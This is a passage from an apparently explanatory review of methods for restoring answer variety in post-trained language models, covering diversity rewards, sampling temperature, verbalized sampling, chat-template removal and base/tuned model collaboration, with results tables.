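| Llama 3.2 3B | 51% | 11% | 3.33 → 3.49 |

In every model, the bonus restored variety in wording more than variety in meaning, as one would expect from a reward for unlikely tokens. The reward score did not fall, but it came from the same reward model used in training.

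### Numbered roles

A model trained with DARLING varies its answers whether or not the user wants variety. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) introduces MODA (mode-conditioned diversity alignment), which makes variety optional. During training, the model answers each prompt six times, once under each instruction from "You are role 1" to "You are role 6". The roles have no descriptions, so the model has to develop any differences between them itself. Users can then run several roles to get varied answers, or leave the role out to get a single answer.

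Each answer's reward is

quality + (gate × distance to the nearest other answer) − penalties

with weights on the first two terms. The gate is 1 if the answer's quality reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise, so a poor answer earns nothing for being different. The threshold comes from five answers that the original model gave to the same prompt. The penalties apply to excessive length, the wrong language and mentions of the role. Using the nearest answer instead of the average distance stops five near-copies from earning a reward because the sixth answer is unusual.

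The paper tests a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters, with and without written reasoning, on open-ended chat, creative prompts and two kinds of scientific task. SBERT diversity is the measure based on embeddings.

| Test | SBERT diversity, no reasoning | Quality, no reasoning | SBERT diversity, with reasoning | Quality, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinity-Chat (open-ended requests) | 0.13 → 0.48 | – | 0.14 → 0.91 | – |
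| NoveltyBench (creative prompts) | 0.22 → 0.47 | 4.58 → 5.47 | 0.26 → 0.80 | 4.90 → 3.39 |
| HypoBench (hypotheses from data) | 0.14 → 0.55 | 4.03 → 3.80 | 0.16 → 0.88 | 3.93 → 3.71 |
| PreScience (ideas for new papers) | 0.16 → 0.18 | 4.25 → 3.96 | 0.14 → 0.19 | 3.79 → 3.68 |

MODA greatly increased diversity on three of the four tests, but it improved quality only on NoveltyBench without reasoning. With reasoning, quality on NoveltyBench fell sharply. An SBERT diversity of 0.91 is also suspiciously high, because good answers to the same request should at least share a subject.

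For Infinity-Chat, the paper reports diversity alongside the model's average accuracy on seven ability tests, which the model took without being given a role. These tests don't measure the quality of the varied answers. Accuracy without reasoning rose from 62.9% to 73.2%, but two multiple-choice tests account for more than four fifths of that rise. The original model already did much better on both when it could reason first, and with reasoning the average across all seven tests rose by only one point. Some of the gain may therefore reflect abilities the model already had.

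MODA's diversity was 77% higher than the original model's when both received the same roles, so the training adds diversity beyond what the role instructions produce. Rewarding diversity alone produced the most varied answers, but their quality collapsed. Rewarding the sum of quality and diversity, without a gate, raised diversity only modestly at a low weight, and at weights of 10 and 100 it damaged the model's ability when the model used its roles.

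In the same experiments, a version of DARLING trained on the original recipe's data kept nearly the same average accuracy, but its score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, fell from 82% to 55%. Although a rival team ran this comparison, the result suggests that developers should test a diversity reward on tasks unrelated to creative writing.

When asked for a well-received book, the original model named *To Kill a Mockingbird* all six times. The trained model named a different book in each of its six roles, but four of the titles contained "night" (*The Night Fire*, *The Night Circus*, *The Night Tiger* and *The Midnight Library*), so it had apparently developed a new repetitive pattern.

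### Keeping the plans from pretraining

Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, address the loss of variety during SFT, which no change to the reward can prevent. They compared base models with their tuned versions in the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, and found that the variety of the stories rose with model size in the base models but fell with it in the tuned ones. In their own training runs, variety also fell as the model fitted the SFT data more closely and as the number of SFT examples grew. They conclude that SFT teaches a model both how to write a good answer and which kinds of answer to give, and that only the first is wanted.

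Annotation-anchored training separates the two:

1. In pretraining, each document follows a short annotation of its content, such as "TOPIC: family relationships" and "ACTION: departure". The model learns to write varied annotations and text that matches them.
2. In SFT, each example contains a request, an annotation and an answer. The model learns only from the answer tokens, so training does not directly teach it which annotations to prefer.
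3. In use, the model writes an annotation and then an answer that follows it.

If z is the annotation and x the request, the target is

P(y | x) = Σ R(z | x) Q(y | x, z)

where R is the distribution of annotations learned in pretraining and Q is the way of answering learned in SFT. Suppose pretraining leads to equal numbers of sea, kitchen and courtroom stories, but 90% of the SFT examples are set at sea. Ordinary SFT would aim for 90% sea stories. The anchored version would aim for a third of each, all written as well as the SFT examples.

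Springer and colleagues measured variety by having a language model label each story's location, genre, narrative structure and five other attributes, then calculating how evenly the labels were spread. In a 2.5-billion-parameter model, anchoring closed about 85% of the gap in variety between the ordinary SFT model and the base model. Larger anchored models wrote more varied stories than smaller ones, unlike ordinary SFT models.

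The method must begin in pretraining, so developers who start from someone else's base model cannot simply add it. The results cover only SFT. Later preference tuning would reward whole answers and could narrow the choice of annotations, unless developers also protected the annotations at that stage.

Samuel, Chang and Iyyer (2026), in *Recovering Diversity Without Losing Alignment*, describe a method for models that have already been tuned. They collect answers from both the base model and the tuned one, have the tuned model rewrite the base model's answers, and remove any that are unsafe or ignore the instructions. They then train the tuned model with DPO on pairs built from the remaining answers, which teaches it some of the alternatives it had stopped giving.

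### Different stories with the same shape

Embeddings and word counts mainly reflect a story's topic and wording. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse*, a 2026 workshop paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, instead examines stories' emotional arcs (how their mood rises and falls) and types of opening. Both became uniform even when training used methods designed to preserve diversity.

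An embedding-based reward would treat ten stories as varied if they differed in setting, characters and vocabulary, even if they all began with the weather and moved from grief to hope. The paper's preliminary diagnosis is that the model exploits preferences hidden in the training signal, and that training then amplifies them.

The target distribution shows how this could happen. Suppose a reward model scores hopeful endings 0.1 higher than bleak ones, and the reference model writes equal numbers of each. At β = 0.05, 88% of the endings in the target distribution are hopeful. A diversity reward that distinguishes sea stories from courtroom stories doesn't change this preference, so both kinds shift towards hopeful endings.

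This finding weakens the results for DARLING, curiosity-driven RLHF and MODA in different ways. DARLING's classifier could separate stories by their structure, but only if the people who labelled its training data did so. The curiosity bonus depends on how unfamiliar the tokens are, and MODA's reward depends on distances between embeddings, so neither measures plot specifically. Springer and colleagues included narrative structure in their labels, but their average over eight attributes could hide a collapse in the variety of any one of them.

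### Choices for a developer

A developer should first consider the breadth of the SFT data, because later stages start from whatever variety SFT leaves. Karouzos and colleagues found the steepest losses of variety in Olmo 3's reasoning line, 78% and 79%, on two sets of questions that call for a range of perspectives. In their view, the line's two teacher models could not supply that range. Since Springer and colleagues found that more examples can reduce variety, a developer should add different sources and kinds of answer rather than only adding more examples like the existing ones.

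The choice of β has risks in both directions. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on exploration in RLVR, notes that weakening the KL penalty can widen the range of problems a model solves, but often makes training unstable, encourages reward hacking or lowers single-attempt accuracy. A low β can also favour a narrow model over a varied one when the network can't represent the ideal target. Dymetman shows that training then prefers the narrow model if

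its lead in accuracy / β > its extra KL divergence from the reference model

Suppose a varied model is right 95% of the time with a divergence of 0.5, and a narrow one is right 97% of the time with a divergence of 3. Training favors the narrow model once the penalty weight β falls below 0.02/2.5, or 0.008, and lowering β further strengthens that preference. MARA still needs a penalty because its correction is proportional to β and is zero when β is zero.

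A diversity reward is safest when a request has many good answers and a reliable check removes the bad ones. It can do harm when only one answer is right. Suppose seven of eight answers give Einstein's correct date of birth and one gives a wrong date. If a reward model scores the correct answers at 0.9 and the wrong one at 0.4, DARLING would give each correct answer a reward of 0.13 (0.9 × 1/7) and the wrong one 0.40 (0.4 × 1), so training would favour the wrong date. A strict check that gives the wrong date zero prevents this, as does limiting the diversity reward to open-ended requests.

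During training, developers should track at least one diversity measure that the reward does not use. MODA's reward relied on distances between embeddings. Without reasoning, its SBERT diversity on Infinity-Chat rose by 265%, but diversity rose by only 18% when measured with a separate classifier trained to detect whether one answer implies another. The two scales are not directly comparable, but a gap this large is a reason to read the answers.

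A judge that played no part in training should score the quality of the same varied answers. Labelling stories by their openings, emotional arcs and endings can reveal sameness that embeddings miss. Length, language and performance on ordinary single-answer tasks also need checking, because problems with each appeared in the experiments with DARLING and MODA. Developers who want human-like text must test for it separately, because the main results for these methods cover only quality and diversity.

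## Drawing varied answers from a finished model

Most people who use a chat model cannot retrain it, but they can change how the software samples tokens and how they word the request. With an open model, they can also use its base version to help write the answer.

### Why a higher temperature adds errors first

Suppose a tuned model choosing a story's setting gives "sea" a probability of 95%, "courtroom" 4% and a garbled word 1%. At a temperature of 2, these become 76%, 16% and 8%. That might be an acceptable trade-off, since "courtroom" gains more percentage points than the garbled word does.

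But a model's vocabulary contains tens of thousands of tokens, and most of them are wrong at any given point. Suppose the same 1% is spread evenly over 10,000 garbled tokens. Temperature raises the rarest tokens most, relative to the favourite, and now there are thousands of them:

| Temperature | Sea | Courtroom | All garbled tokens together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 4% | 1% |
| 1.2 | 85% | 6% | 9% |
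| 1.5 | 46% | 6% | 48% |
| 2 | 9% | 2% | 89% |

The courtroom stays below 7% at every temperature. Errors also accumulate over an answer, so at a temperature of 1.2, a text with ten such choices would be free of garbling only 39% of the time.

Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Diversity in Language Models*, analyse the effect of temperature with two measures. Precision is the share of a model's output that is plausible under a reference distribution, and recall is the share of the reference distribution that the output covers. In their simplified model, precision falls as temperature rises, while recall commonly rises to a peak and then falls below its value at a temperature of 1. They recommend training a model for coverage and then lowering the temperature to regain precision.

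Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling More, Getting Less*, examined 14 models and found two separate problems. One is that the probability distribution over next tokens is very steep at the top and has a long tail. Suppose probability falls by the same factor from each rank to the next, and only the top two tokens are valid. To make the invalid third token 10,000 times less likely than the first, the second must be 100 times less likely, so the model almost always picks the first. Under this assumption, they prove that near-perfect validity limits a model to about 1/2ᵐ of the valid answers, where m is the number of points at which the text could validly branch. With ten branching points, that is about one answer in a thousand.

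The other problem is that the model ranks some invalid tokens above valid ones. This limits the usual remedy of cutting off the tail. Top-k sampling keeps a fixed number of the most likely tokens, top-p keeps the smallest set of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, and min-p keeps tokens above a set fraction of the most likely token's probability. All three keep the top of the ranking, so none can keep a valid token at rank 500 without also keeping the invalid ones above it.

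To measure the loss, Banayeeanzade and colleagues completed a text starting from each of many candidate tokens and had a judge model label each token as valid or not. They sampled only from valid tokens for the first two steps of an answer. When at least 80% of the output had to be valid, embedding diversity reached 0.40, compared with 0.33 for top-k, 0.29 for min-p and 0.25 with no filter. The spread in each figure was 0.11 to 0.15, so the differences are uncertain. Labeling the tokens takes too many model calls for everyday use.

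Temperature may affect the variety of answers even less in models that reason at length. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (Yang, 2026) finds that tuning concentrates probability in the early part of an answer. Written reasoning extends this concentration to later parts and makes the output less sensitive to sampling settings.

### Raising the temperature only where it is safe

A single temperature applies to every token, although a mistake matters more at some tokens than at others. In a math word problem about sports gear, a model can introduce the price of the cleats in many ways, but if it writes 30 instead of 20, the final answer will be wrong.

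Troshin, Mohammed and colleagues (2025), in *Control the Temperature*, define the risk of sampling at a given point as

risk = accuracy with the most likely next token − average accuracy with a sampled next token

In both cases the model finishes the answer by always taking the most likely token. A small classifier trained on such measurements uses the model's internal state to predict whether a position is risky. The software takes the most likely token at risky positions and samples at a high temperature elsewhere.

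They tested this selective sampling on Llama 3.1 8B, drawing 25 answers per problem at a range of temperatures. The score is the area under the curve of accuracy against diversity, so it rewards a method that keeps both high:

| Method | School mathematics | Reworded school mathematics | Pre-algebra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective sampling | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| Min-p | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Top-p | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.21 |

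The advantage was small at temperatures up to 0.5 and grew above that. At a temperature of 1, the classifier chose the most likely token at 2% of positions in school mathematics but 37% in pre-algebra.

Troshin and colleagues counted diversity only among correct answers, so mistakes could not raise it. But they measured it by wording, so one solution phrased in 25 ways would score well. The classifier also works for only one model and requires problems with checkable answers. Stories have risky positions too, such as the second time a character's name appears, but no program can label them by checking a final answer.

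### Reward against likelihood

Sampling settings also affect average quality. The target distribution of RLHF satisfies

log π*(y) = log π_ref(y) + r(y)/β − log Z

Tan, Valvoda and colleagues (2024), in *A Probability-Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models*, average this equation over a large set of sampled answers. The average of log π*(y) settles near −H, where H is the entropy of the tuned model's distribution. Rearranging gives

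average log π_ref(y) + average r(y)/β ≈ log Z − H

The right-hand side is constant, so a set with a higher average reward must have a lower average likelihood under the model before preference tuning. At β = 0.1, raising the average reward by 0.1 lowers the average log-probability by 1, which makes a typical answer about 2.7 times less likely under the earlier model. If that model has learned human text well, the answers in a higher-quality set are less like what people typically write.

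Tan and colleagues sampled answers from a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters, combining five sampling methods with five temperatures. Across sets of answers, average reward and average log-likelihood had a correlation of −0.93. Higher temperatures gave less likely text with a higher average reward.

Across single answers, the correlation was +0.38, so more likely answers tended to score better, as typicality bias would predict. When a relationship reverses if one compares groups instead of individuals, it is called Simpson's paradox. Because of it, a developer here cannot infer the effect of a sampling setting by looking at which single answers score well.

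The proof is weaker support for this advice than it seems. It concerns samples from one model at its normal settings, and in a large set of samples both averages settle near fixed values, leaving little room to trade one for the other. The wide range in the experiment came from changing the settings, and its 50,000 data points are resamples from only 25 settings. The scores also came from the reward model used in training, so people might not have preferred the high-temperature answers. At some temperature, the text must become garbled enough to lower even the reward.

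### Asking for several answers and their probabilities

Zhang and colleagues leave the sampling settings alone and reword the request. They argue that a collapsed model gives the most typical response to any prompt, but that what is typical depends on the prompt. For "Tell me a joke about coffee", it is one stock joke. For a request for five jokes with their probabilities, it is a spread of jokes resembling the spread the base model learned. Their method, verbalized sampling, works as follows:

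1. The prompt asks for five responses, each with a numerical probability. It can also require every probability to be below a threshold such as 10%, and lower thresholds give more varied responses.
2. The software repeats the request until it has enough answers, for example six times for 30.
3. If the user needs only one answer, the software picks one at random, either with equal chances or according to the stated probabilities.

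In creative writing, this raised embedding diversity to between 1.6 and 2.1 times the level of a direct request. Human raters also compared pairs of outputs, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

| Task | Direct request | Request for a list | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, just asking for a list produced over 90% of the gain, but for poems and stories, most of the gain appeared only when the prompt also asked for probabilities.

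Larger models gained 1.5 to 2 times as much diversity as smaller ones. The basic prompt somewhat lowered writing quality, as judged by a Claude model, and smaller models lost more. Two longer versions, in which the model reasoned first or continued the list over several turns, improved quality in the larger models.

Zhang and colleagues also tested human-likeness by having models play people being asked to donate to charity. With verbalized sampling, the simulated donations came closer to the real ones, and GPT-4.1 did about as well as a small model trained on the human conversations. The models' wording was still harder to read than people's. The researchers also had models write 1,000 mathematics questions to train smaller models on. The smaller models averaged 36.1% on three benchmarks when the questions came from verbalized sampling, 34.3% when they came from plain lists, and 30.6% when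 they came from direct requests.

Other researchers doubt that the probabilities add much. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compares verbalized sampling with prompts that simply ask for all the answers to a question. The table shows the percentage of answers covered when a model could give up to 100:

| Prompt format | Model | List only | With probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | Llama 8B | 92.4 | 93.8 |
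| Plain prompt | GPT-4o | 92.8 | 87.2 |
| System prompt, as in the original method | Llama 8B | 83.0 | 89.3 |
| System prompt, as in the original method | GPT-4o | 76.3 | 77.6 |

Adding probabilities helped in three of the four cases. But for both models, the plain list covered more than the original form of verbalized sampling, so the format of the request mattered more than the probabilities. These were simple questions with many short answers, where a model can list everything it knows. Poems and stories may benefit more.

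Asking a model to state probabilities is more useful when the goal is the distribution itself. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) reports an experiment on choosing travel destinations from about 300 airports. When a model named one destination at a time, 300 draws gave a degenerate distribution at temperatures of both 0.2 and 1.0. When it stated a whole distribution, the five most likely destinations received 58% and 46% of the probability, respectively. The stated distributions were broader, but the comparison does not show that travellers would choose in those proportions.

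### Removing the chat template

Software normally wraps each request to a chat model in a template, a set of special markers showing where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. The same markers surround every example in the model's post-training. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) tested whether the markers make the model's answers less varied.

Five tuned models received the same requests with and without the template, across nine tasks. Their output was more varied without the template in 41 of the 45 comparisons. On one set of short stories, removing it doubled Llama 3 8B's embedding diversity from 0.19 to 0.38. In another test, a model wrote 1,024 news items, which were overwhelmingly about science with the template and covered sport, health and politics without it. A higher temperature did not remove the difference.

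Replacing the special markers with meaningless ones recovered only a little variety. Putting the plain words "user" and "assistant" around the request still produced less varied output than giving the request alone. The models appear to have learned to associate a particular way of answering with the layout of a conversation, not only with its exact markers.

The diversity scores do not measure whether the extra variety was usable. Without a template, a tuned model may revert to continuing text, and an irrelevant continuation would still count as different. Yun and colleagues trained models with various formats and found that using the same format in training and in use mattered for school mathematics and for instructions with strict rules, but hardly for factual knowledge. It is therefore reasonable to try dropping the template for stories, but not for mathematics. Users of hosted chatbots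 usually cannot try this, because the company's software adds the template.

### Letting the base model write some of the words

A developer who has both versions of a model can use the base version for variety and the tuned one for quality. *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* starts from this comparison, with ten answers per prompt to requests from real conversations:

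| Llama 3 8B | Different meanings in 10 answers | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 8.13 | 1.28 |
| Tuned | 2.58 | 7.62 |

The base model is 3.15 times as diverse as the tuned model, and the tuned model's reward is 5.95 times as high. The reward ratio means less than the diversity ratio because a reward scale has no natural zero.

The method, BACo, lets the two models take turns within a single answer. Its best version applies these rules, switching only between words:

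1. If the tuned model's most likely next token is punctuation or formatting, the tuned model writes it.
2. Otherwise, if the base model's most likely token has a probability below a threshold γ, the base model writes the next token.
3. In all other cases, the tuned model writes.

The second rule takes high uncertainty in the base model as a sign that several continuations would be acceptable. For example, the base model's uncertainty is likely to be high after "You should visit", so the base model supplies the name of the place, while the tuned model keeps the sentence coherent. Raising γ increases the share of the text that the base model generates.

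To compare methods over their whole range of settings, the paper measures the area under each one's curve of diversity against quality, averaged over 22 pairs of measures. BACo scored 0.403, an earlier method that inserts tuned tokens into base text scored 0.261, the tuned model at various temperatures 0.186, and the base model 0.098. The only prompting methods in the comparison were paraphrased requests and repeated requests within one conversation, so the result does not rank BACo against verbalized sampling.

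Four human annotators found BACo's answers more diverse than the tuned model's on 79% of creative prompts and 64% of conversational ones. They also rated BACo's answers higher for quality, giving them 4.04 out of 5 on the creative prompts, compared with 2.83 for the tuned model's. That gap is puzzling because a reward model had scored the two about equally (5.85 and 5.93).

Choosing between the models at random raised the variety of wording much more than the variety of meaning, so the rules for choosing between them matter. In longer stories of similar quality, BACo also varied the turning points and the rise and fall of emotion more than the tuned model did.

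Running two models takes more memory, and many companies do not release their base models. With a high γ, one of the models sometimes ends the answer too early. The base model has had no safety training, so the paper recommends filtering the output.

### Is the variety still in the weights?

Karouzos and colleagues concluded that changes at inference (when the model is in use) cannot by themselves undo diversity collapse. The results for verbalized sampling and BACo seem to contradict this conclusion, but the three experiments changed different things.

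Karouzos and colleagues removed only the written reasoning and still requested one answer. Their experiment therefore provides little evidence about what the same weights would produce in response to a different request.

Zhang and colleagues used verbalized sampling to generate poems from successive versions of Tülu 3 70B. The base model's embedding diversity was 45.4%. After DPO, direct requests kept 23.8% of that diversity, while verbalized sampling kept 66.8%. Both methods used the same weights, so the model must still have been capable of much more variety than direct requests brought out.

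The size of the recovery is less certain, because a model writing a list has its earlier answers in context and can avoid repeating them. Suppose six calls each return the same five unrelated poems. The average difference between pairs among those 30 poems would be 83% of the maximum, even though all six lists were identical. One user looking for options would still benefit, but a thousand users making the same request would all be choosing among the same five poems.

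Some evidence suggests that the model's knowledge of the wider distribution survives too. When Zhang and colleagues asked Claude 4 Sonnet to name US states and give each a probability, the probabilities, averaged over ten trials, closely matched how often each state appears in a large pretraining corpus (KL divergence of 0.12). However, a model might arrive at similar figures from what it knows about the states, such as their populations, without recovering the distribution it learned in pretraining.

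BACo cannot show whether a tuned model still contains varied answers, because it also uses a base model that never went through post-training. Replacing that base model with another tuned model lowered the score on creative prompts from 0.474 to 0.014. Most of BACo's added variety therefore comes from the base model, and the method would work even if tuning had erased every alternative from the tuned model.

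The evidence fits a narrower version of Karouzos and colleagues' claim. Training makes the model's default answers alike, and neither raising the temperature nor removing the reasoning reliably reverses that, but changing the request can still draw out some of the alternatives. How many can be recovered probably depends on how the model was trained. Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 Think learned from different data, and learning from two teachers may have left the Think models with fewer alternatives to recover. Testing verbalized sampling, bare requests and BACo on the same Olmo 3 checkpoints, with human ratings of quality, would show how much of the lost diversity each can restore.
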